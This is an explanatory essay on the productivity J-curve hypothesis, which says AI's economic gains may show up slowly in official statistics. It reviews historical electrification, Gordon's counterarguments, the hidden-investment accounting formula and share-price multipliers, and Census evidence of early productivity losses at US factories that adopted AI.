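# The productivity J-curve: why AI's economic gains may arrive slowly

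## The productivity paradox and the historical case for delay

The productivity J-curve is a hypothesis about how a major new technology distorts measured productivity growth. Measured growth is too low at first because firms are spending on new processes, skills and software that national accounts mostly leave out. It later becomes too high because those uncounted assets have begun to yield output. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the idea with artificial intelligence in mind, to explain why AI may take years to make an economy visibly richer.

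People often use the term "productivity J-curve" to cover several claims: that gains already exist but the statistics miss them, that firms actually lose output while they reorganise, and, most boldly, that large gains from AI will follow. Any of these could be true without the others. The oldest evidence, from the history of electric power and computers, is mostly about whether the gains from important technologies have arrived late before, and why.

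Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more equipment and when total factor productivity (TFP) rises. TFP growth is the part of output growth not explained by growth in measured labour and capital. If output grows by 3 per cent and extra labour and capital explain 2 percentage points of that, TFP growth is 1 per cent. Because it is a residual, it reflects better technology and organisation but also any errors in measuring output, labour and capital. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". A general purpose technology, such as steam, electricity or computers, is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

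### From Solow's remark to the puzzle of 2017

Robert Solow, an economist at MIT, wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (12 July 1987, according to Reed College's *Case of the Day*). Economists have since called this the Solow paradox. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, US labour productivity grew 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973 but 1.2 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997, while total factor productivity growth fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent.

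There may not have been a paradox. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviewed the common explanations, including that computers were not "everywhere" in the economic sense because they made up a small share of the capital stock. Consistent with this, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that computers supplied 0.56 per cent of the services that US firms drew from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. Solow was writing near the start of this build-up. Productivity growth revived in the mid-1990s, and for about a decade the paradox seemed largely resolved.

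US labour productivity growth then slowed again, from 2.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2016. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, first circulated in 2017, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) contrasted this slowdown with the rapid advance of machine learning. Error rates in labelling photographs from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, had fallen from over 30 per cent in 2010 to under 5 per cent in 2016, about the human level. Yet productivity growth had also dropped in 28 of the 29 other rich countries with comparable data, and leaving out the crisis years 2008 and 2009 made little difference. They considered four explanations for this paradox.

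The simplest explanation for the paradox is false hopes, meaning that the technology will matter less than enthusiasts expect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give examples of earlier optimism that proved wrong. Nuclear power never became too cheap to meter, passenger jets no longer fly faster than sound, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected artificial intelligence to be "substantially" solved within a generation. They still argue that dismissing the optimism would be premature, because even a few existing technologies could together produce a noticeable gain.

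Mismeasurement would mean that the gains have arrived and the statistics miss them. People spend a great deal of time on smartphones and social networks that cost them little, so these services barely register in GDP. The trouble is that a constant error cannot produce a slowdown; the error has to grow. David describes an attempt to make it grow for the earlier slump. He and Abramovitz supposed that official price indices overstated inflation by 1.6 points a year, and they put the whole error in hard-to-measure industries such as construction, trade and finance, whose share of output was rising. Even on these extreme assumptions they could explain only 12 per cent of the slowdown in labour productivity. For the slowdown after 2004, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four studies, with different data and methods, that also reject mismeasurement as the main cause. (The J-curve is a claim about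 mismeasurement too, but it concerns investment by firms, where this argument is mostly about benefits to consumers.)

A third possibility is that a few firms capture the benefits while others waste effort fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, targeting online advertisements and automated trading, have many zero-sum aspects, and the gap between leading and average firms had widened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept this as evidence that the gains were unequal, but they doubt that the waste was large enough to cancel them out.

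"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" favours implementation lags as the explanation for slow productivity growth despite rapid progress in AI. It takes time to build up enough of the new equipment to matter, and more time to discover and install the redesigned processes, trained staff and data it needs. Online shopping was already hyped in the late 1990s, but it made up only 0.2 per cent of US retail sales in 1999. It was only nearing 10 per cent two decades later, after the industry had built a distribution network and customers had changed their habits. The explanation is attractive because it allows investors' optimism and weak productivity statistics to both be accurate in a period of rapid change, since investors are betting on future gains and the statistics measure past output.

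In the 2017 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson wrote that lags had "likely been the biggest contributor" to the paradox. They were right to hedge, because a transformative technology can have almost no visible effect on productivity statistics in its first decade, just like a disappointing one. Lags and false hopes would therefore look alike in the data for 2005 to 2016. The case for lags has to rest on other evidence, most of it from the history of the electric motor.

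### How factories took up electricity

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and when one broke, a whole room of machines stopped. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how this arrangement changed over the next half-century.

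At first manufacturers replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. During the 1890s some adopted "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could switch off an idle department, and they typically burned 20 to 25 per cent less coal. But fuel or purchased electricity made up between 0.5 and 3 per cent of production costs, so saving power could not reduce total costs much.

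The large gains came with "unit drive", a separate motor on each machine. Once the shafts had gone, a factory owner could place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, light the room properly and extend the building without rehanging anything. A breakdown now stopped one machine. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Devine concludes that unit drive became the commonest form of electric drive only after the First World War. His figures for US manufacturing show the timing:

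| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that at least half of US factories remained without electricity until 1919, about thirty years after the shift to alternating current began. This figure counts factories, while Devine's measures the share of horsepower, which gives more weight to big plants. The two are therefore not interchangeable, but both place the halfway point at about the same date.

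In explaining the delay, Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that established firms were so good at the old way of working that they could not see or absorb the new one. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give more weight to money. Steam-era plants still worked, and scrapping them did not pay until electricity from central stations became cheap, after about 1914. Conditions in the 1920s then favored building new plants. Equipment was also an obstacle, because unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive and toolmakers had to redesign their machines around the motor.

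Evidence from individual plants further complicates the historical case. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which covers North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, points to large gains for factories that electrified, and to finance and infrastructure among the reasons why many did not. This lag differs from the kind a J-curve requires, because a mill owner waiting for a loan or a power line is not building up hidden capital.

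David and Wright find that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth quickened in 13 of 14 industrial groups, which suggests a common cause. They attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and a change in the labour market. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer.

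### Two productivity series compared

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare US labour productivity from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and the internal combustion engine were spreading, with the same measure from 1970 onwards. They align the two series by setting the earlier one to 100 in 1915 and the later one to 100 in 1995. In both, about 25 years of slow growth were followed by a decade of faster growth, from 1915 to 1924 and from 1995 to 2004, and then another slowdown. In the earlier series, the slowdown lasted from 1924 to 1932, after which growth picked up to 2.7 per cent a year between 1933 and 1940. They infer that a general purpose technology can deliver its gains in more than one wave, and that AI might bring the next wave of the computer age.

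They add that the past upswing is "no guarantee" of another. The resemblance is weak evidence for a forecast. It rests on two cases, and the two accelerations line up because of the years chosen as 100. The economy was also recovering from the Great Depression between 1933 and 1940, and it is not obvious that electric motors caused the gains of those years. In the manufacturing figures that Devine uses, output per hour rose by about 5.6 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929 and by only 2 per cent a year from 1929 to 1937. The second period includes the slump, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a second wave in the factories where unit drive had taken effect.

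### Gordon's pessimism and the reply

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, draws a much more pessimistic lesson from the same century. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, Gordon (2012) divides modern growth among three industrial revolutions: steam and railways; then electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water; then computers and the internet. The inventions of 1870 to 1900 took a hundred years to have their full effect and were, he argues, largely responsible for fast productivity growth from 1890 to 1972. Computers revived that growth only from 1996 to 2004. Many of the great changes could happen only once, such as running water ending the need to carry water home. In 1885 the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of it. Gordon also lists six "headwinds", including an ageing population, weak schooling, inequality and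 debt, that would hold incomes back even if innovation kept its pace.

In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), Robert Gordon estimated that labour productivity in the whole US economy grew 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75 per cent from 1970 to 2006 and about 1 per cent from 2006 to 2016. He expected the effect of AI to be "evolutionary". His examples of AI at work were customer-service voice systems and Amazon's book recommendations, so this part of his argument concerns a much weaker technology than today's. His forecast was also milder than his reputation suggests. In slides from June 2018, *The Case Against a Major Revival of Productivity Growth*, he argued against expecting a return to growth of 2.5 to 3 per cent a year, but allowed that growth of 1 to 1.5 per cent might already be on its way.

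Gordon accepts that productivity gains lag behind new technology, and he gives electricity a longer lag than his opponents do. They disagree about whether the gains from computers are exhausted, and whether AI is a new wave of technology or the last part of the computer wave.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a bad decade says almost nothing about the next. They took US data from 1948 to 2016 and regressed average growth over ten years on average growth over the ten years before. For labour productivity the fitted line is

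next decade's growth = 1.949 + 0.0857 × previous decade's growth,

with both rates in per cent a year. An extra point of growth in one decade goes with less than a tenth of a point in the next. The R-squared, the share of the variation that the previous decade accounts for, is 0.009, or under 1 per cent. For TFP it is 0.023. Put the 1.3 per cent of 2005–2016 into the equation and it gives about 2.1 per cent for the following decade, close to the post-war average.

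This is a good answer to anyone who simply extends the recent trend, but a weaker one to Gordon. The 50 observations are overlapping ten-year averages that span only about seven separate decades. With errors grouped by decade, the standard error of the coefficient is 0.284, more than three times the coefficient itself, so the data are also consistent with half of any slowdown carrying over. The return to 2.1 per cent also assumes that the post-war average still applies. Gordon's main argument is that it does not, because the inventions that produced it cannot be repeated.

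### A worked case for optimism

If past growth is a poor guide, one can instead estimate the gains from particular technologies, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues do for driverless vehicles. In 2016 about 3.5 million people in US private industry drove for a living, out of 122 million private non-farm employees. If automation let 1.5 million drivers do the same work, the economy would produce the same output with 120 million workers. Output per worker would rise by 1.7 per cent (122/120 = 1.017), or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years. A similar calculation for call centres, with AI replacing 60 per cent of 2.2 million workers, gives about 1 per cent, or 0.1 points a year.

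The arithmetic is right, and it shows how much optimists need. Growth had fallen by 1.5 points a year between the two periods, and offsetting that would take about nine technologies as large as driverless vehicles within one decade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see these cases as a fraction of what AI could do, and they expect more from knock-on changes, such as shared cars that no longer sit parked 95 per cent of the time. But the gains from driverless vehicles could also be smaller. Gordon points out that many truck drivers also unload goods and carry them to the door, and someone would still have to do that work.

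The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the change would take ten years. Nothing in the calculation supports that figure, and the lag thesis gives reason to doubt it. If the change took thirty years, as the redesign of factories did, the gain would be under 0.06 percentage points a year, too small to notice in the national figures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves expect that developing and building the vehicles would at first employ more workers than the number of drivers displaced.

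### How far the analogy carries

Triplett objected that computers and dynamos are too different to compare, because computer prices fell much faster than the price of electricity. David replied with estimates that the real price of computer services fell 7.9 per cent a year in 1987–1993, against 7 per cent for electric power over 1899–1948. He also found that computers' share of equipment services and factory-floor motors' share of mechanical power had grown at nearly the same rate early on, about 26 per cent a year. Speed alone is therefore no reason to reject the comparison, but similar rates do not show that the same mechanism was at work, and David warned that such matches are more likely than not to be coincidence.

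A more serious problem is that the comparison includes electricity and the computer because they succeeded. In 1900, electricity was much praised but had little effect on productivity. The same was true of nuclear power in 1970, and no productivity surge followed. A slow start is expected of both general purpose technologies and failures, so it is not evidence that AI will follow the same path as electricity. A fair test would start with all the technologies that informed people once expected to transform the economy and count how many did so after a long delay.

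Calling AI a general purpose technology also doesn't settle much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued in 2017 that AI meets the definition because it has the potential to spread widely and prompt further inventions, but sceptics dispute that potential. David and Wright had already complained that lists of such technologies, which by then included lasers and the factory system, were growing so long that history may not have contained that many revolutions.

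David used the dynamo only to argue that in 1990 it was too early to be disappointed in computers, because a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on TFP growth after it has passed the halfway mark in its spread. He said explicitly that he was not predicting that a surge must come, and that no one could infer the shape or pace of what lay ahead from the path of electrification.

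## How hidden investment bends measured productivity

David's comparison gave economists a reason for patience but no way to estimate how far off the official statistics might be. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson try to estimate this error in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Their model covers only measurement and doesn't predict how much a new technology will eventually add. The name echoes a J-curve in trade economics, where a fall in a currency often worsens a country's trade balance before improving it.

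### Work that does not count as output

In growth accounting, the method behind TFP figures, statisticians weight the growth of each input by its share of income. Suppose workers receive two-thirds of income and the owners of capital one-third. If hours worked grow by 1 per cent and capital by 4 per cent, labour accounts for 0.67 percentage points of output growth and capital for 1.33, and any output growth above 2 points counts as TFP growth. The weights are right only under perfect competition, when each input earns what it adds to output.

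Suppose a wholesaler with 100 staff wants its customers to order online. It takes ten people off their usual work to design the ordering process, train colleagues and teach customers to use it. Hours worked stay the same and sales fall by about a tenth. The ten people's work will be useful for years, but it does not count as output, so measured productivity also falls by about a tenth. Later the ten return to their old jobs, and the new process lets everyone sell more. The process does not count as capital either, so all the extra sales look like TFP growth, even though some of them are a return on the earlier investment.

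National accounts count software and R&D as investment but mostly leave out the training and reorganisation that go with them. Bijnens, Konings and Putseys point out in *Unveiling the J-curve* that firms often record such spending as an intermediate input, like materials used up during the year.

Hidden investment therefore causes two opposite errors. Syverson (2022) explains in the lecture slides *The Productivity J-Curve* that the missing output makes productivity look too low and the missing input makes it look too high, so the net error depends on timing. Firms have to build intangible capital before they can use it, so the missing output comes first.

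### The formula

Economists usually take capital's share of income to be whatever wages leave over. With hidden investment, that share is too small. Suppose measured output is 100 and firms also build hidden capital worth 4. Total output is 104, and somebody has earned the extra 4. Wages are already known, so the 4 belongs to the owners of capital, whose weight in the calculation should be 4 points larger. Correct accounts would add 0.04 times the growth of hidden investment to output growth, and subtract another 0.04 times the growth of capital as an input. In the paper's first draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) write the error as

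true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = Σ (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g(I) − g(K)).

- λ is the value that investors put on a unit of some type of capital once a firm has installed it, and z is the price the firm paid for it. Their ratio, λ/z, is the intangible multiplier. If a $1 computer adds $3 to a firm's market value, the multiplier is 3, and the extra $2 stands for hidden capital and adjustment costs.
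- I is the amount of this capital that firms buy in a year and Y is measured output, so zI/Y is measured investment as a share of output.
- g(I) is the growth rate of that investment and g(K) the growth rate of the capital stock.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for all types of capital.

Suppose a new technology has a multiplier of 3. Early on, investment in it is 2 per cent of output and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the capital stock grows by 5 per cent. The error is (3 − 1) × 0.02 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.006, so official figures understate TFP growth by 0.6 percentage points. Years later, investment is 4 per cent of output but grows by only 3 per cent a year, while the stock grows by 8 per cent. The error is then (3 − 1) × 0.04 × (0.03 − 0.08) = −0.004, so official figures overstate TFP growth by 0.4 percentage points.

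If true TFP growth were 1.1 per cent a year throughout, the official rate would be 0.5 per cent in the early phase and 1.5 per cent in the later one. Official growth would rise by a full percentage point even though true growth had not changed. A later surge in the statistics is therefore weaker evidence of a technology's benefits than it looks, because some of the gain occurred in the earlier years.

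The error disappears once investment and capital grow at the same rate, as they tend to in the long run. Suppose a fifth of the capital stock wears out each year and firms buy new capital equal to a quarter of the stock, so the stock grows by 5 per cent. If investment grows faster than that, it rises relative to the stock, and the stock's growth speeds up until the two rates converge. The reverse happens if investment grows more slowly. As the rates converge, the last bracket in the formula goes to zero and so does the error, however large the multiplier. Firms are still building and using hidden capital, but the missing output and the missing input cancel out.

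That is the result in the 2018 draft, and it is slightly too neat. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised the draft in January 2020, they measured true growth relative to total output, including the hidden part:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g(I) − g(K)),

where η is hidden investment's share of total output and g(I) is now the growth of hidden investment. In steady state the last term is zero but the first still contains (1 − η). If η is 4 per cent and measured TFP growth is 1 per cent, an overstatement of 0.04 points remains for good. With measured TFP growth of 1 per cent, the errors in the two examples become 0.54 and 0.44 points instead of 0.6 and 0.4, so the simpler formula is good enough for most purposes.

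### Reading hidden capital from share prices

The value of installed capital, λ, can't be observed directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from what investors pay for companies. Suppose every firm that buys $1 of computers also spends $2 on training people to use them. The training doesn't appear on the balance sheet, but a buyer of the company gets the trained staff along with the computers and should be willing to pay $3. Across many companies, each extra dollar of computers will then be associated with $3 of market value, and a regression of market value on companies' measured assets recovers that figure.

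Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran such regressions on listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, with about 268,000 annual observations. A dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value, and a dollar of R&D capital with $2.16 to $2.84, depending on which differences between firms, industries and years they controlled for. When they added a rough measure of organisational capital, built from companies' past spending on sales and administration, the R&D figure fell to between $1.51 and $1.95. Part of the R&D premium evidently reflected other things that research-heavy companies also spend money on.

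For computers they had no comparable company data. They assumed a multiplier of 10 for both hardware and software, slightly below an earlier estimate of about 12. Syverson's slides, which postdate the article, give the results for hardware and software, and the revised draft the one for R&D:

| Type of capital | Multiplier | Adjusted TFP level compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | estimated year by year | 1.6% lower (end of 2017) |
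| Computer hardware | 10, assumed | 3.7% higher (2016) |
| Software | 10, assumed | 12.4% higher (2016) |

A large stock of hidden capital need not distort measured productivity growth. In R&D, for example, companies have invested at a fairly steady rate for decades, so the two errors nearly cancel. Hardware investment grew quickly in the 1990s and then slowed, so by the end of the period official figures overstated TFP growth by about 0.3 points a year. Software investment has mostly kept growing faster than the capital stock. The revised draft puts the resulting understatement of TFP growth at up to 1.25 points a year in the late 1990s, close to zero in 2010, and 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

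Hardware comes closest here to a complete J-curve, but the formula produces the curve's upturn as soon as investment slows. Nobody observed the hidden capital producing anything, so the upturn is not independent evidence that it did.

For hardware and software together, the 2021 article puts TFP 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. The 2018 draft, which also included R&D, put it 22 per cent above at the same date. (The draft also gives a figure of 15.9 per cent, but for the end of 2004.) Both versions assumed a multiplier of 10 for computers, so better accounting was enough to cut the estimate by more than a quarter.

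### Can share prices bear the weight?

A share is a claim on future profits, and a company can earn high profits without having built anything useful. If the companies that own a lot of software also face little competition, investors will pay more for them, and the regression will count their market power as hidden capital. The model excludes this only by assuming perfect competition. Investor overoptimism would also inflate the estimate of hidden capital. The yearly estimates for R&D swing widely with overall share prices, but the stock of trained staff and good procedures is unlikely to change that much.

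Investors' mistakes matter even more for the second half of the J. The model assumes that firms invest sensibly and investors price the results correctly, so hidden capital eventually yields output worth what it cost. If firms wasted much of the money, the early dip was a real loss and there is no hidden capital to produce a rebound.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that share prices only have to be right on average. They can also point out that the coefficient on ordinary assets is about 1, when general overoptimism should have inflated that too, and that the R&D premium remains when they compare a company with itself in other years. They claim only that hidden capital and high market values go together, not that the first causes the second. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of general overoptimism, but it is less convincing on market power, which could easily be concentrated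 in the companies that do the most research or own the most software.

The multiplier of 10 is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a 2002 paper by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, who found that $1 of computer capital went with about $12 of market value. The standard error was $4, so two standard errors either way gives a range of $4 to $20. The estimate covered hardware and software together, but the J-curve paper applies it to each separately and to half a century of data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite two later studies with similar values, but Brynjolfsson co-wrote one and Rock wrote the other. They also show results for multipliers of 5, 3 and 2, and maintain that the gap for software is notable even then. By the simple formula, the error is proportional to the multiplier minus one, so a multiplier of 5 would cut software's 12.4 per cent to roughly 5.5, and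 a multiplier of 2 would cut it to about 1.4.

The multiplier also does not separate hidden capital from adjustment costs, the output that a firm actually loses while it reorganises. Both make an installed computer worth more than its price, because a rival would have to bear both to catch up. The model treats the sum of the two as an asset. Share prices cannot show how much output went uncounted and how much firms lost.

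### Two attempts to do better

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, estimate the software multiplier instead of taking it from earlier work. They use data on listed companies in the United States, Japan, Britain, France and Germany from 2006 to 2020. They find that software caused official US figures to understate TFP growth by up to 1.4 points a year, twice the peak of 0.7 points that they attribute to the original article for the years after 2006. With R&D and organisational capital included, the US error reached 1.6 points in 2019. The software error was much smaller in the other countries, staying below 0.4 points for most of the period in Britain and Germany and roughly flat in France and Japan.

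This supports the original result for the United States, though less firmly than it seems from the numbers. Bounfour and colleagues also lacked software figures for individual companies, so they multiplied each company's total assets by its industry's software share and added an allowance for subscriptions based on a Japanese survey. This method assigns similar amounts of software to two companies of the same size in the same industry, whatever they use. The American result would also appear if investors paid more for US technology companies because of their market power.

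Some of the multipliers outside the United States came out below 1, which would mean investors value software or research at less than it cost. Bounfour and colleagues call these values "anomalies", attribute them to statistical limits or inefficient markets, and replace them with the average for all five countries. They report that using 1 instead does not change their conclusions, and the US estimates needed no replacement. But if a multiplier above 1 is taken as evidence of hidden capital and one below 1 as evidence of a fault in the market, it is hard to see what result could count against the method.

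Bijnens and colleagues measure spending on software, R&D, design, training and organisation using records of transactions between Belgian businesses, not share prices. They too find a J-curve, at the level of the firm. This evidence is better because it starts from what firms spent, but a pattern among Belgian firms cannot establish the size of the error in US national figures.

### The slowdown after 2004 remains

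Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson began with the puzzle of weak productivity growth after 2004, so the obvious use for their adjustment is to see whether the weakness goes away. It gets worse:

| Average TFP growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Adjusted, 2018 draft | 2.53 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Adjusted, 2020 revision | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

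The revision already contains the published article's figure of 15.9 per cent, so 1.49 is the better figure to compare with the official 1.23. In 2022 Syverson still answered "No" to the question of whether the J-curve explains the slowdown, and added that the slowdown was larger after adjustment, at least through 2018.

Hidden investment does not explain the productivity slowdown, because a measurement error has to grow to produce one. Earlier mismeasurement theories failed for the same reason. Hidden investment added 0.57 points a year to TFP growth in the first period, when firms were buying computers and software rapidly, and only 0.31 points in the second. To remove the slowdown, the second figure would have to be 1.8 points, nearly six times as large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that they hold the multiplier for computers constant and that a higher one in recent years would raise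 the later error, but it would have to be far higher to remove the slowdown.

Hidden investment in computers and software may well have made the United States richer than the official figures show, by trillions of dollars on one estimate, but it doesn't explain why growth fell. The broader argument about implementation lags still stands, because firms may not have been using the newest technology much before 2017.

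### Was AI already large enough to matter?

US GDP grew by 2.72 per cent a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 2.17 per cent a year from 2010 to 2017. In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much hidden AI investment would account for the difference. The gap of 0.55 points, applied to the 2017 GDP of $19.5 trillion, comes to $107 billion. Companies made measurable AI investments of $26 billion to $39 billion in 2016, so explaining the gap would have required $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment for each measured dollar. They called this "not implausible", given the much higher ratio for computers. They also conceded that AI spending had been several times smaller a few years earlier, so AI could not explain much of the gap in those years.

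The concession should have gone further, because $107 billion covers only one year's shortfall. Hidden investment that stays at $107 billion makes the level of measured GDP 0.55 per cent too low, but it does not keep reducing growth. It would have to rise by about $107 billion a year to take 0.55 percentage points off growth every year. After seven years it would be near $750 billion, or 19 to 29 times the measured investment in AI, so hidden AI investment cannot have been a main cause of the slow growth of the 2010s.

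The 2020 revision describes AI's effects on measured productivity as "small but growing". Brynjolfsson went further in public. In *A calm before the AI productivity storm*, an article for MIT's business school, Relihan quotes him as thinking that AI "may be in the early part of the J-curve now". Relihan adds that a surge is only a matter of time, but the model does not support that certainty, because it takes the value of the hidden capital from investors' expectations.

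Syverson's slides contain a more careful calculation for Australia in 2022, when measured AI investment was about 1.9 billion dollars. If each measured dollar came with 5 dollars of hidden investment, true GDP would be 0.4 per cent higher than the official figure. Forecasters expected AI investment to grow by 24 per cent a year. At that pace, the formula implies that official figures would understate TFP growth by at most 0.1 percentage points a year. The error rises in proportion to spending, so a country that invested ten times as much relative to its output, with the same growth rates and ratio of hidden to measured investment, could be understating its productivity growth by most of a percentage point.

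## What firm data and national statistics show

Records from individual plants separate real losses from uncounted output better than share prices do, because they show what each plant produced, how managers ran it and how much half-finished work it held. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed such study of AI and covers American factories. It combines two US Census Bureau surveys, for 2017 and 2021, with the bureau's production records. Brynjolfsson is one of its four authors, so it is not an independent test of his theory, but it does not depend on what investors believe.

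### Small average losses in American factories

The 2021 survey was mandatory and covered about 28,500 plants. Managers reported whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used technologies such as machine vision. Only about 23 per cent of US plants used any AI. McElheran and colleagues combined the managers' answers into an index of AI use, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely plants differ.

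In a simple comparison, plants that used more AI also produced more. This difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for size and industry, because big plants both produce more and use more AI. When they also controlled for management, staff education, plant age and capital, a one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33 per cent lower total factor productivity.

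A gap this small could also arise if struggling plants are quicker to try AI, because AI users would then look less productive even if AI did not lower their productivity. In the same data, plants with lower labour productivity in 2019 used slightly more AI in 2021, although the link is statistically weak. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), concludes that earlier productivity does not predict AI use.

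A second dataset, which covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, partly avoids this problem. It lets researchers compare each firm with itself over time, so lasting differences between firms cancel out. McElheran and colleagues assume that almost no firms used AI in 2012. On that assumption, an increase in AI use of one standard deviation by 2017 was associated with a productivity loss of about 1.9 per cent. Two quite different comparisons give losses of similar size, which is better evidence of an early dip than either alone.

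### Where the 44 per cent comes from

The study's most striking figure, a TFP loss of about 44 per cent, comes from an instrumental variable. This is something that changes how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. The instrument is whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle to using AI, as about 12 per cent did. The other plants used 0.083 standard deviations more AI, and their value added was about 6 per cent lower with the same number of workers.

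If the difference in AI use is the only reason for that 6 per cent gap, dividing the gap by 0.083 gives the effect of a full standard deviation in AI use. In logarithms this is −0.064/0.083 = −0.77, a 54 per cent fall in labour productivity. Allowing for capital as well gives the 44 per cent fall in TFP.

The estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the plants whose decision depended on having the expertise. Plants with a strong case for AI would have hired the experts they lacked, and those with no use for it would not have adopted it even with experts, so the instrument doesn't change their decisions and they don't contribute to the estimate. Marginal adopters make up about 3 per cent of plants. They were 60 per cent less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised and about half as likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters, so they probably had poor data and little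 support. McElheran and colleagues found no significant loss when they used a different instrument, the manager's statement that AI was already in wide use at the plant.

The figure is uncertain even for marginal adopters. Its standard error implies a range from about 13 to 65 per cent, and dividing the 6 per cent gap by 0.083 multiplies any bias in it by twelve. Such bias could arise if, for example, a manager who has never looked into AI does not name expertise as an obstacle, since that manager's plant might be unproductive for unrelated reasons.

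McElheran and colleagues tested for this kind of problem among workshops that make small custom orders and firms with a single plant, two groups in which the instrument does not predict AI use. If the manager's answer were linked to productivity other than through AI use, the link should appear in these groups too. They found no significant link, but the margins of error are wide enough to include the same 6 per cent gap, so the test can't rule the problem out.

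### Real costs and a slow recovery

McElheran and colleagues find that AI adoption causes real losses, which they attribute to "costly adjustment (not just mismeasurement)". In their instrumental-variable estimates, AI use led plants to install more robots, employ fewer people and hold more half-finished goods, which the industry had long tried to reduce. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cost a plant about $11 million in profit, roughly what the average plant earned in a year.

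In one of the study's examples of a real loss, an AI system could tune a production line by trial and error, and some of the settings it tries would be worse than the old ones. The plant never gets back the output it loses on those runs, although what the system learns may be worth more later. Still, the study does not show how much of the dip is real loss and how much is uncounted investment.

Plants at least 25 years old had an estimated TFP loss of 68 per cent, while younger plants showed no significant loss. Older plants that adopted AI also abandoned management practices that had worked for them, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. To estimate how much this mattered, McElheran and colleagues took the effect of good management on productivity from earlier research, including an experiment in Indian factories.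 They calculate that dropping the practices would by itself lower TFP by about 32 per cent, which they describe as roughly half of the 68 per cent loss. The share is about a third when measured in logarithms, which can be added together, unlike percentage losses of this size. After losing 32 per cent, a plant would have to lose another 53 per cent of what remains to be down 68 per cent.

Plants can also gain from AI that they don't use themselves. McElheran and colleagues estimate that labour productivity was about 40 per cent higher at plants without AI when other plants in the same firm used it. This estimate relies on a version of the same instrument and is just as uncertain, but if it is even partly right, the company as a whole loses less than the adopting plant does.

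Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years, which is evidence for the upward half of the J. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 per cent more growth in employment, 0.5 per cent more in revenue and 0.3 per cent more in labour productivity. McElheran and colleagues also report a labour productivity gain of about 2 per cent for younger businesses, but under their equation that figure applies to firms that have only just opened. The gain for a ten-year-old firm is about 0.8 per cent.

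If labour productivity rises 0.3 per cent every four years, the average adopter needs over twenty years to recover the 1.9 per cent lost between 2012 and 2017. The comparison is rough because the gain is in labour productivity and the loss is in TFP. Even the 0.3 per cent may be too high, because firms that failed before 2021 drop out of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their growth estimates are probably biased upwards.

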